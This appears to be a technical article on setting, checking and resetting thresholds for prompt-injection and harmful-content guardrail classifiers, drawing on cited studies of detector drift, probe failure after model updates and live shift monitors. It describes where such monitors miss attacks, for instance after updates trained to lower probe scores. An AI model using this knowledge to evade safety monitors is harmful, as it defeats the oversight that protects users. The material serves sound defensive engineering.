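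These detection rates are somewhat optimistic because Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless inputs used for the test, whereas an operator would have to choose T in advance. Both agent benchmarks are also simulations, so real tool outputs such as web pages may produce different block rates.

### When resetting the threshold is not enough

A new threshold can correct for a shift in all scores together, but it can't help when the classifier has become worse at ranking attacks above harmless prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) provides evidence of both problems. Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on 694 prompts, chose each threshold on 149 others and kept it fixed for four test sets. One test set came from the same sources as the training data. The other three combined attacks and harmless prompts from new sources.

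The table shows the results for DeBERTa, averaged over three splits of the original data. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts at the frozen threshold. The detection rates come from each test set's own ROC curve, so they show what an operator could achieve by using the correct labels to reset T.

| Test set | Macro-F1, frozen T | Detection at 1% limit | Detection at 10% limit |
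|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.93 | 74% | 97% |
| New harmful requests, ordinary instructions | 0.75 | 34% | 59% |
| New injections, hard-benign prompts | 0.73 | 35% | 64% |
| Larger injection benchmark | 0.64 | 10% | 45% |

At the frozen threshold, the average of the two error rates was 24%, 25% and 33% on the three new sets. Akinrele and Gowda don't report the two rates separately, so the results don't show how much of the error came from false alarms.

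The drop at the 1% limit is less certain than it looks because the first test set has only 40 harmless prompts. With so few, a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and a threshold that blocks none of the 40 could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The results at the 10% limit are more reliable and show the same pattern. Even with T reset on the new data, DeBERTa missed 36% to 55% of the attacks.

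ProtectAI v2, a released detector, also did much better on one kind of traffic than on another. At a 5% limit, it caught 33% of the attacks in the larger injection benchmark, slightly more than DeBERTa's 29%. On the set with hard-benign prompts, it caught only 0.3%, while DeBERTa caught 60%.

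## How should a threshold be chosen to withstand shifts?

To withstand shifts, a threshold needs room on both sides. The table applies five rules for choosing T to the running example, whose plateau runs from L = 2.33 to U = 2.72. T − L is how far harmless scores can rise before the benign limit is broken, and U − T is how far attack scores can fall before the attack limit is broken. A negative number means T already breaks the corresponding limit.

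| Rule | T | Benign block rate | Attack success rate | T − L | U − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default 0.5, score σ(x) | 0.00 | 50% | 0.003% | −2.33 | 2.72 |
| Default 0.5, score σ(3(x − 2.5)) | 2.50 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Highest F1, half of inputs attacks | 1.99 | 2.3% | 2.2% | −0.34 | 0.73 |
| Highest F1, 1 in 1,000 attacks | 3.58 | 0.02% | 34% | 1.25 | −0.86 |
| Benign block rate of 1% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 0 | 0.39 |
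| Lowest cost, a miss costs 1,000 blocks | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | −0.33 | 0.72 |
| Lowest cost, a miss costs 100 blocks | 2.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Middle of the plateau | 2.52 | 0.6% | 7.0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

### The default, the best F1 and a fixed block rate

The first two rows describe the same guardrail with its raw score x converted to two different scales. A threshold of 0.5 falls on the plateau on one scale, but on the other it equals the mean score of harmless inputs and blocks half of them. A default of 0.5 therefore works only if the developer's scale places it within the operator's limits.

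There is one principled argument for 0.5. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the cheapest cutoff for a calibrated probability. For a guardrail, it is

c_block / (c_block + c_miss),

which equals 0.5 when a missed attack and a wrongful block cost the same. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much, the cutoff is about 0.0099. The formula also requires scores that are calibrated for the share of attacks in real traffic. In the running example with one attack in 1,000, the probability of an attack reaches 0.5 only at x = 3.73, where 39% of attacks pass. If the developer had calibrated the scores on a test set that was half attacks, 0.5 would correspond to x = 2.0.

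Recalibrating the scores may not help. Temperature scaling, the simplest method Roitman describes, divides every logit by the same number. With two classes, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, which division leaves unchanged, so a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.5 blocks the same inputs as before. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a guard whose average calibration error fell from 4.3% to 1.5% after temperature scaling. The remaining error, 0.015 on the score scale, is still larger than a cutoff of 0.0099.

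Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 is no safer, because that threshold depends on how common attacks are in the validation set and can be nearly arbitrary when the F1 curve is flat.

An operator can set a threshold from a fixed benign block rate without attacks or cost estimates. But this puts T exactly at L, so a rise of 0.2 in harmless scores increases the block rate from 1% to 1.7%. The rule also can't show whether the guardrail has a plateau, because it uses only harmless inputs. Aiming for a lower block rate than the real limit leaves some room for shifts. An operator who can accept 1% but aims for 0.5% gets a threshold of 2.58, which allows harmless scores to rise by 0.25 before the block rate reaches 1%.

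### Minimum expected cost

A small change in T shows where the expected cost per input is lowest. Let p be the share of attacks in the traffic, f the density of harmless scores and g the density of attack scores. Raising T by a tiny step dT lets through the attacks that score within that step, which adds p·g(T)·c_miss·dT to the cost. It also lets through the harmless inputs in the same step, which saves (1 − p)·f(T)·c_block·dT. At the cheapest threshold, the two amounts are equal:

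g(T) / f(T) = (1 − p)·c_block / (p·c_miss).

In words, the ratio of attack density to benign density at T equals the ratio of benign to attack traffic, with each kind of traffic weighted by the cost of its error. In the running example, the left side is e^(4T − 8), so

T = 2 + ¼ · ln[(1 − p)·c_block / (p·c_miss)].

With one attack in 1,000, the threshold T that minimizes expected harm is 2.00 if a missed attack is as harmful as 1,000 wrongful blocks, and 2.58 if it is as harmful as 100. A tenfold change in this ratio therefore moves T by 0.58, and a tenfold error in the share of attacks moves it just as far, but the plateau is only 0.39 wide. T lies on the plateau only if a missed attack is between about 56 and 271 times as harmful as a wrongful block.

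Provost and Fawcett point out that costs and class proportions are seldom known exactly and that both can change while a system is in use. In one of their examples, harmless cases outnumber the others five to one. If a missed case is 25 times as costly as a false alarm, rather than equally costly, the required density ratio falls from 5 to 1/5. In the running example, that would lower T from 2.40 to 1.60.

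The threshold also depends on whether a missed attack means one that passes the detector or one that succeeds. In Biswas's test of injections hidden in documents, only 38% of those that passed the detector worked on the target model. If c_miss is the harm from a successful attack, the operator should multiply it by the chance that an attack works once it passes the detector, which raises T by 0.24 in the running example.

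An operator can also weight the error rates, as Kramár and colleagues did for their cyberattack probes. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, using weights of 50 for blocking ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for blocking hard-benign prompts. Their validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so only the first two weights applied, a ratio of 10 to 1. The same weights give T = 2.58 in the running example. They make a missed attack count about 100 times as much as a wrongful block if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 1,000 times as much if one in 10,000 is.

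Applying a cost ratio to raw error counts can give a very different threshold from applying it to counts reweighted for how common attacks are. 0DIN suggests minimising the total cost of missed attacks and false alarms, and gives an example in which a missed attack costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. It also recommends testing at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. With equal numbers of each, minimising the total cost in the running example gives T = 1.25, which blocks 11% of harmless inputs. Reweighting the counts to one attack in 1,000 inputs gives T = 2.98, which lets 15% of attacks pass.

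### Why the minimum cost is flat

Small changes to T near the threshold with the lowest total cost barely change that cost, even though they change both error rates. The table uses the cost ratio of 100 and moves T by 0.1 in each direction. Costs are for 100,000 requests, with one wrongful block counted as 1.

| T | Benign block rate | Attack success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.48 | 0.67% | 6.4% | 1,302 |
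| 2.58 | 0.50% | 7.7% | 1,272 |
| 2.68 | 0.37% | 9.3% | 1,299 |

Across these rows, the benign block rate falls by 44% and the attack success rate rises by 46%, but the cost stays within 2.4% of its minimum. Raising T slightly from its minimum-cost value adds about as much cost from missed attacks as it saves in wrongful blocks, and the difference grows with the square of the change in T.

Because the cost curve is flat near its minimum, a finite test set locates the lowest-cost threshold only roughly. A small error in T raises the cost only slightly if the cost estimates are right, but it could still break one of the limits. The flat curve also lets an operator move T some way towards a value that withstands shifts better.

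### Dividing the room in proportion to the shifts

Let a again be the largest expected rise in harmless scores and b the largest expected fall in attack scores. A natural way to divide the plateau is to make the margins on both sides of T the same multiple, k, of the shift they protect against:

T − L = k·a and U − T = k·b.

Adding the two equations gives W = k·(a + b), so k = W/(a + b) and

T = L + W · a/(a + b).

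T is the midpoint of the plateau if a = b, and lies closer to U if harmless scores are likely to move further than attack scores. Any other threshold would make one of the two multiples smaller than k, so T allows the largest proportional error in the estimates of a and b before either limit fails.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the rule gives T = 2.59 and k = 1.31 in the running example, so both shifts could be 31% larger than expected before the threshold failed. The midpoint, 2.52, narrowly fails at the expected shifts, because a rise of 0.2 in harmless scores would increase the block rate to 1.01%.

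If k is below 1, no threshold can withstand both shifts. The formula still gives the threshold that comes closest to doing so in proportional terms, but the operator should record that the margin is too small. L, U, a and b must be on the same scale, preferably logits.

### When the cheapest threshold lies elsewhere

This rule ignores costs, so the middle of the plateau can be far from the threshold with the lowest cost. The table compares the two thresholds for three cost ratios, assuming an attack rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same cost units as before.

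| Cost of a missed attack, in wrongful blocks | Cheapest T | Cost at the cheapest T | Cost at the midpoint, 2.52 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.15 | 279 | 652 | 134% |
| 100 | 2.58 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 4,548 | 7,558 | 66% |

The increases in the first and last rows are large, but in both cases the lowest-cost threshold breaks one of the limits. An operator who trusts a cost ratio of 1,000 should reconsider a 1% limit on benign blocking, because it is too strict for that ratio. Moving T within the plateau cannot resolve a conflict between the limits and the costs.

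If the operator knows only that the ratio is between 10 and 1,000, the midpoint is a reasonable hedge, with a cost at most 2.3 times the minimum. A threshold of 2.00 would have a cost 8.2 times the minimum if the true ratio were 10, and a threshold of 3.15 would have a cost 4.4 times the minimum if it were 1,000.

With a reliable cost estimate, an operator can combine the two rules by choosing the lowest-cost threshold between L + a and U − b, the range that survives the expected shifts. For shifts of 0.2 and 0.1, that range is 2.53 to 2.62. At a cost ratio of 100, the lowest-cost threshold is 2.58, which is within the range. At a ratio of 1,000, the cost is lowest at 2.00 and rises steadily from there, so the operator would choose the lower end of the range, 2.53. This method leaves a smaller safety margin on one side.

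### Several kinds of traffic and attack

A single threshold for several kinds of traffic and several attack families has to lie between the highest L and the lowest U. Suppose the running example describes chat messages, and harmless emails score 0.1 higher on average, so L is 2.43 for emails. If a second attack family has a mean score of 3.9, its U is 2.62. The shared plateau then runs from 2.43 to 2.62, a width of 0.19, which is half the original.

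The narrower plateau also protects against a change in the mix of groups, because if every group meets the limit, the pooled rate meets it whatever the proportions. If the threshold was set on pooled data, the pooled rate may no longer meet the limit when the mix changes.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They studied a related setting, in which language models answer multiple-choice questions or decline when too uncertain. With one threshold for all questions, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of resampled trials when the mix of question groups changed. They then set a threshold for each group, divided the permitted chance of failure among the groups, and used a broader group's threshold when the narrower one gave no answer. On one benchmark, two of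 the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the single threshold. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models declined every question.

An operator could also use separate thresholds for different kinds of traffic if the system can reliably tell the kinds apart, as when tool outputs and user messages arrive through different channels. This is risky when an attacker can choose the category. If prompts in one language face a higher T, attackers can switch to that language. Attack families can't have their own thresholds, since the system doesn't know in advance which family a prompt belongs to.

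### Estimating the shifts

Past changes are the most direct evidence for a and b. For each change, the operator calculates L and U before and after it, with the same classifier and the same scale. The rise in L is an estimate of a, and the fall in U is an estimate of b. A change in the safe direction counts as zero. Three kinds of comparison are useful:

- **Model versions:** score the same stored prompts with each past version of the model or classifier.
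- **Languages:** compare the edges for each language with those for the language of the calibration set.
- **Traffic samples:** compare harmless inputs from different weeks, customers or products.

The simplest cautious choice is to allow for the largest shift seen so far. If past and future shifts come from the same process, the next shift exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). With nine past shifts, there is a 10% chance of a larger rise in L and the same chance of a larger fall in U.

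Sampling error can look like a shift. In the running example, L has a standard error of 0.12 with 1,000 harmless prompts, so the difference between two independent samples has a standard error of 0.17. An apparent rise of 0.2 between two weeks could easily be noise. Comparisons between model versions are more precise because the same prompts go through both.

Estimates from one model may not carry over to another. At the 5% threshold that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated instructions, GradSafe blocked 7.8% of real user messages on Llama-2 but 30.4% on Mistral. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread, these rates would correspond to rises of 0.23 and 1.13 standard deviations. (The Mistral version of GradSafe was their own adaptation.)

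Rebuilding the classifier can also cause a shift. MTK detected every SAA attack on Mistral with its released random seed, which determines the reference prompts among other things, but the median detection rate over 50 seeds was 30%. The released seeds ranked first or second out of 50 by average AUROC on all four models, so tests of the released version probably overstate how well a typical rebuild would perform. An operator who expects to rebuild such a detector should include several rebuilds when estimating b.

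If the highest *L* already includes email, *a* should cover future changes in each kind of traffic but not the known gap between emails and chat messages, which would otherwise be counted twice.

### From stored scores to a documented choice

The procedure below starts with stored scores and ends with a choice that someone else can check.

1. **Set the limits.** Decide on the highest acceptable benign block rate for each kind of traffic and the highest acceptable attack success rate for each family. Write down the rule for choosing T before looking at the results.
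2. **Collect and split the inputs.** Label harmless inputs by traffic type and attacks by family. Keep a separate test set, with all versions of one prompt on the same side of the split, and remove anything the classifier saw in training.
3. **Store the raw scores.** Record logits, the classifier version and the input format.
4. **Find the edges.** Calculate L for each traffic type and U for each family, using conservative quantiles to allow for sampling error. Take the highest L and the lowest U.
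5. **Estimate a and b** from past changes.
6. **Choose T.** If W is at least a + b, use T = L + W·a/(a + b), or the cheapest threshold between L + a and U − b if the costs are reliable. Otherwise, change the system as described below.
7. **Test once.** Measure both error rates for every group on the test set, without adjusting T afterwards.
8. **Document the choice.** Record T, the direction of the scale, the limits, L, U, W, a, b and k, together with the data, dates and group sizes behind them.

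An operator can fully specify the rule in the first step, as *ShiftGuard* does. Among the candidate rules that meet its error bound, it picks the one that accepts the most calibration images. It breaks ties by choosing the smaller error bound and then the smaller threshold, so nobody makes a choice after seeing the results.

Removing training data in the second step takes some research into what the guardrail was trained on. 0DIN lists WildChat among its guardrail's training data, so harmless WildChat prompts would probably make L look too low for that product.

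The test set can also contain a deliberate shift. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested the false-alarm rate using only coding prompts. They also tested much longer prompts, and one variant of their maximum-based probe blocked 82% of long ordinary prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones at the same threshold. This failure would not have shown up in a test set drawn from the same source as the validation prompts.

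The record should describe the deployment as well as the model. 0DIN's sample code for self-hosting cuts prompts off after 512 tokens, while its hosted service splits longer prompts into pieces and scores each one. The same model and T can therefore give different decisions on long prompts.

### When no plateau is wide enough

The most direct remedy is a better classifier, because it can increase the distance between L and U. In the running example, a threshold can survive shifts of 0.2 and 0.1 only if the two means are at least 3.91 standard deviations apart. Kramár and colleagues found that probe design mattered much more than random variation between training runs. In typical runs, their best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a simple linear probe. This gain was 13 times the typical gain from choosing the best of 100 random seeds.

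Improving U for one attack family can lower it for another, as Tehabsim and colleagues found when they added SAA-like reference prompts to MTK. After any such change, the operator has to recalculate every edge.

Another option is to use two thresholds. The system passes inputs below T_low, blocks those at or above T_high, and sends the band between them to a person or a slower, more accurate model. If that second check made no mistakes, the two thresholds could meet the survival conditions separately:

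T_high = L + a and T_low = U − b.

The band's width is then a + b − W, which is how much too narrow the plateau is. With shifts of 0.3 and 0.2 in the running example, the plateau is 0.11 too narrow, and the band runs from 2.52 to 2.63. Only 0.16% of harmless inputs fall in it before the shifts, so the check would add little work.

A real second check makes mistakes. If it blocks a share β of the harmless inputs in the band and passes a share μ of the attacks there, the system's error rates are

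benign block rate = B(T_high) + β·[B(T_low) − B(T_high)],

attack success rate = A(T_low) + μ·[A(T_high) − A(T_low)].

Suppose the mean attack score is 3, so there is no plateau, and the second check blocks β = 5% of the harmless inputs it sees and misses μ = 10% of the attacks. With thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5, the system blocks 0.92% of harmless inputs and lets 9.1% of attacks pass, which meets both limits before any shift. The operator has to measure β and μ on inputs from the band, because these are probably harder than average for the second check too.

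In that example, 6% of harmless traffic goes to the second check. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the band contains about 250 harmless inputs for every attack. People could hardly review that many, and 0DIN warns that queues full of false alarms burn out reviewers, but a language model can handle the volume more easily.

Kramár and colleagues tested this arrangement with a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlapped. The best setting sent 8% of queries to Flash according to their main results, but about 3% according to an appendix. Sending more queries to Flash raised the error because the probe was more reliable than Flash on inputs with extreme scores.

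They also found that a band centered on a single threshold is usually not the best choice. Their method starts by sending every validation input to the language model. It then returns inputs to the probe from the two ends of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per language model call saved. The two thresholds can therefore end up at different distances from the middle.

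A band works only if the classifier's mistakes fall inside it. The reasoning guardrail in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* scores almost every input at 0 or 1, so any band between those values would be nearly empty. 0DIN says its guardrail suits review tiers because most scores are near 0 or 1, and gives the example of reviewing prompts that score 0.5 or higher and automatically blocking those that score around 0.9 or higher. But it also says that a very low false-alarm rate requires thresholds near 0.99, so some false alarms must score above 0.9, where the system would block them without review.

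An operator with such a guardrail can send every flagged input to the second check, however high its score. The second check must then be more accurate on attacks, because it can release even the most obvious ones. With a mean attack score of 3 and a first threshold of 1.5, it could pass at most 3.6% of the attacks it received, but it could block up to 15% of the harmless inputs it received and still meet the 1% limit.

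## How is a threshold checked and reset after deployment?

After a change, an operator can check the benign block rate without labelling anything new by rescoring the labelled harmless prompts used to set T and counting how many the guardrail now blocks. The operator needs labelled attacks to measure the attack success rate and new traffic to detect a change in the traffic itself.

### Rescoring stored harmless prompts

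The stored prompts need rescoring whenever something that affects the scores changes. A new version of the protected model can multiply the benign block rate several times, and retraining the classifier can shift its scores. Retraining is routine; OpenAI, for example, writes that it has continuously improved the classifier for its image generator with new training. Chat formats and default system messages also affect scores, so the stored prompts should go through the same steps as real requests.

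The simplest check is to count how many stored prompts now score at or above T. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, this count starts at about ten. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim test an alternative that uses all 1,000 scores. It estimates how many times larger the benign block rate has become:

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀).

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before the change, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities after it. Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies above z. Shire and Kim average G over five probes and raise an alarm if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

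In the running example with T = 2.52, suppose the mean harmless score rises by 0.2 and the spread grows by 10%. The estimated block rate rises from 0.59% to 1.75%, so G is 3.0 and the check raises an alarm. If only the mean rises, G is 1.7 and there is no alarm, even though the block rate of 1.02% exceeds the 1% limit. An operator with a fixed limit should multiply the old measured rate by G and compare the result with the limit, instead of waiting for the rate to double.

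Shire and Kim tried several checks on 156 pairs of a model update and a model layer. They counted a pair as damaged if its benign block rate at the frozen threshold at least doubled or fell by at least half. About 103 pairs were damaged, as measured on harmless prompts that the check hadn't used.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
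| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule, which applies Duan's criteria for a stale probe, missed almost everything because the updates barely changed the ranking. The estimated rate and the direct count did about equally well, so an operator with enough stored prompts can use the count. The formula is more useful when the target is very low. With 1,000 prompts and a 0.1% target, the count depends on a single prompt, whereas G uses all the scores but relies heavily on the assumption that the far tail is normal.

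The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between two distributions. Its statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which show the share of scores below each value. When two samples of 1,000 come from the same distribution, this gap exceeds about 0.06 in 5% of comparisons. For normal scores, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations produces a gap that large but raises a 1% block rate to only 1.5%. The test therefore often flags changes too small to count as damage. It also reacts to changes in the middle of the distribution, far from T.

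An alarm also needs a well-chosen threshold. A fifth check, average thresholded confidence, flagged only 47.9% of damaged combinations. But it ranked damaged combinations above undamaged ones slightly better than G did, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952, so a different alarm threshold might have made it competitive.

G's results are less even than the averages suggest. For the Qwen2.5 update, it caught an average of one of the 3.2 damaged layers, and for the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, it wrongly flagged two of the three undamaged ones. When Shire and Kim shifted every score by a constant, it cleared only 56.8% of undamaged cases. Its alarms may also be less reliable elsewhere, because about two-thirds of the original combinations were damaged. If only one update in ten were damaging, half of G's alarms would be false at the rates in the table. That is tolerable because responding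 to an alarm takes little effort.

### Resetting the threshold

The repair is to reset T using the new scores of the stored harmless prompts, without changing the classifier. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in each of the nine first-phase cases. The benign block rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average. With 1,000 other harmless prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02.

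These are averages over many random splits of the prompts, so a single reset is less precise. An operator who wants a high chance of staying below 1% can apply the umbrella algorithm to the new scores.

The stored prompts must also represent current harmless traffic. Shire and Kim cite another 2026 paper, *The base case*, in which resetting a threshold on harmless inputs from a different population didn't return the rate to its target. The operator must protect the stored prompts from tampering, since anyone who can change them can change the threshold.

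Resetting the threshold to keep blocking the same share of live traffic works only while the share of attacks stays the same. Suppose 1% of requests in the running example are attacks and T is 2.33, so the guardrail blocks 1.9% of all traffic. If attacks grow to 5% and the operator keeps blocking the top 1.9%, T rises to about 4.3 and detection falls from 95% to 39%. Shire and Kim measured the same problem when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%. In the seven cases that used Aegis 2.0 prompts, this method left detection at 21% to 23% and the benign block rate well below its target.

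Two other repairs change the probe's inputs without changing T. The first recalculates the average and spread used to put each activation on a common scale. This worked on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but on live traffic with 1% harmful prompts, it raised the benign block rate to 5 to 24 times its target. A likely reason is that the probe is built for inputs where zero lies midway between the two classes, and recalculating moves zero to the average of live traffic, which is close to the harmless prompts.

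The second repair, which Duan proposed for probes that no longer rank inputs well, maps the new model's activations back to the old model's. It kept the AUROC high, but the AUROC had not been the problem in these cases. The benign block rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cases with one way of fitting the map, and in six with another. An operator who uses either repair still has to measure the block rate at T.

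### Why detection needs attacks held in reserve

Resetting T on harmless prompts doesn't guarantee that detection will recover, because the calculation doesn't use attack scores. Mistral's base-to-instruct update had doubled detection on Aegis 2.0 at the frozen threshold. The reset brought the benign block rate back to about 1%, but detection fell to 35.1%, below the 39.6% measured before the update. In most other cases, detection after the reset was close to or above its pre-update level.

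Detection can also fall without changing any benign check. If the mean attack score in the running example drops from 4 to 3.5 and harmless scores stay the same, G is exactly 1 and a reset does not change T. At T = 2.52, the attack success rate rises from 7% to 16%.

An operator needs a held-out set of labelled attacks to score before and after each change. These attacks should not be used to train the classifier or choose the threshold, because detection of familiar attacks can stay high while detection of new ones falls. The set also needs enough attacks from each family to reveal a drop in detection that affects only one family.

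Shire and Kim tested such a reserve against 30 model updates that they had trained to lower the probe's scores on one category of harm. The reserve held between 47 and 99 labelled harmful prompts for each of three categories, and an alarm went off if detection in any category fell by more than a set amount. Eight of the 15 more strongly manipulated updates cut detection in the target category by at least 10 percentage points, both at the frozen threshold and after a reset. The reserve flagged all eight. For at least five of them, neither the AUROC rule nor G had raised an alarm, and the updated model otherwise behaved normally.

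Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the results of their attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it, so the perfect score is probably optimistic. The reserve was better at detecting a loss than at measuring it. Its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in only five of nine cases. This is unsurprising with so few prompts, since each prompt in a category of 47 accounts for about two percentage points. The reserve works only for the categories it covers and only while attackers don't know what is in it.

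### Watching live scores

Stored prompts stay the same, so they can't show that users have started asking for different things. Leong's monitor watches the live scores instead and needs no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes it in four steps:

1. Save the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference.
2. Keep a sliding window of the same number of recent scores.
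3. After each new input, calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between the window and the reference.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a limit.

Leong set the limit by running the monitor on 50 streams with no shift, recording the highest statistic in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values. About 3% of unshifted streams should then produce a false alarm. On 200 new streams per classifier, the measured rate was between 2.0% and 9.5%.

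The main test combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. The monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of them, counting only runs in which a matching stream without the shift triggered no alarm. With a window of 100, the alarm came after an average of about 40 shifted inputs.

Leong points out that these shifts were drastic. The reference consisted of harmless prompts and the shifted streams were mostly harmful ones, so the test doesn't show that the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. In the running example, replacing 40 of the 100 scores in the window with attack scores creates a gap of about 0.38 between the two distributions. A rise of 0.27 in the harmless scores, enough to double a 1% block rate, creates a gap of only 0.11 even after it affects the whole window. Two samples of 100 from the same distribution differ by more than 0.19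 in about 5% of comparisons, so the monitor would usually miss this smaller shift. A larger window would make the shift easier to detect but would delay the alarm.

Ordinary variety in the traffic also caused false alarms. In Leong's test on mixed production traffic, the monitor's false alarm rate rose to 5.4 times the original level unless he reset the limit on representative traffic. An alarm is therefore a reason to label a sample of recent inputs, but it isn't enough on its own to justify moving T.

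The sliding-window monitor has no guarantee against false alarms over an unlimited period. Leong also tested a betting test, which can have one. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each score s, multiplies it by

1 + λ(s − μ),

where μ is the mean score without a shift and λ is a bet that depends only on earlier scores. If the mean hasn't changed, no betting strategy can expect to make money. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. But this requires bounded scores and the true value of μ. Leong estimated μ from 500 scores, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to his results.

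### Conformal adaptation

After an alarm, Leong's method tries to keep the classifier's decisions reliable by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble recent traffic. It needs the old labelled examples and recent unlabelled inputs:

1. For each calibration example, calculate a nonconformity score v, which is high when the classifier does badly on it. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the correct class.
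2. Train a logistic regression to tell the old inputs from the recent ones, using the classifier's embeddings (its internal numerical representation of each text). Convert the result into a weight w for each example, which estimates how much more common such inputs are now than before. Keep the weights between a fixed minimum and maximum.
3. Find the smallest cutoff q for which the examples with v ≤ q have at least a share 1 − ε of the total weight, where ε is the tolerated error rate and the total includes the weight of the new input.
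4. For the new input, list every class whose nonconformity score is at most q. If the list contains exactly one class, use it. Otherwise, abstain.

For example, suppose 10% of the calibration examples are questions about computer security, but half of recent requests are. Each security question should get a weight of 50/10 = 5, and each other example 50/90 ≈ 0.56. The cutoff then depends much more on how well the classifier handles security questions.

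When new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, all the weights are equal and the method is ordinary conformal prediction. The list then contains the correct class with probability at least 1 − ε. Weighting extends this guarantee to a shift in the inputs if the correct class for any given input stays the same, the old data include some examples of every kind of new input, and the weights are exact. Leong estimates the weights and restricts their range, so he claims no guarantee. He reports that the method often failed in his tests.

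For three of the four classifiers, the reweighting failed without warning. The embeddings have so many dimensions that the logistic regression separated old and recent inputs perfectly. Every calibration example therefore looked unlike recent traffic and received the same minimum weight, which left the calibration data unadjusted. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two random samples from the same distribution, so perfect separation doesn't prove that the traffic has changed.

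Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped. For shifts over time, the share of lists that contained the correct class rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, another released guardrail. Leong didn't measure this for the other four kinds of shift. He also tested the monitor and the adaptation separately, so the results don't show how well they work together.

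Even with exact weights, the guarantee wouldn't ensure that a guardrail stays within its two limits, because it covers harmless inputs and attacks together. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a classifier that calls everything harmless is correct 99.9% of the time and stops no attacks. An operator would need a separate guarantee for each class, and still need a second check for inputs on which the method abstains. Resetting T on a fresh sample of labelled harmless traffic is simpler, and its assumptions are easier to verify.

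### Precision in live use

Precision can change even when the scores and T don't, because it depends on how common harmful inputs are. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material in images. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the classifier's risk scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first. A threshold on those scores therefore determines how much work the reviewers have.

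OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

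Comparing the two tools at the same number of abusive images found is sensible, because their thresholds may be on different scales. But it doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed. Counting those misses requires a labelled test set, for which OpenAI used material from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Such a set can be used to measure detection, but the precision measured on it doesn't carry over to uploads, where abusive images are presumably much rarer.

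Among early users of the classifier, fal reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, while invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a ban is a decision about a user and fal's figure covers only the highest scores. Even if both companies had used the same threshold and counted the same thing, a roughly eightfold difference in the ratio of abusive to harmless images would be enough to explain the gap.

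Amazon disclosed a much lower figure for 2025. It scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models, and filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected CSAM. Human review confirmed 4,376 of them, or 0.4%, and Amazon retracted the rest. Amazon gives no threshold and says it scans training data for known material, so the scan may have matched files against a database without using a risk score. Either way, reviewing a random sample of 500 flags before filing would probably have found only about two real cases, few enough to show that something was wrong.

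The same kind of sample lets an operator estimate the benign block rate in live traffic. When attacks are rare, it is approximately

B ≈ (share of traffic blocked) × (1 − precision).

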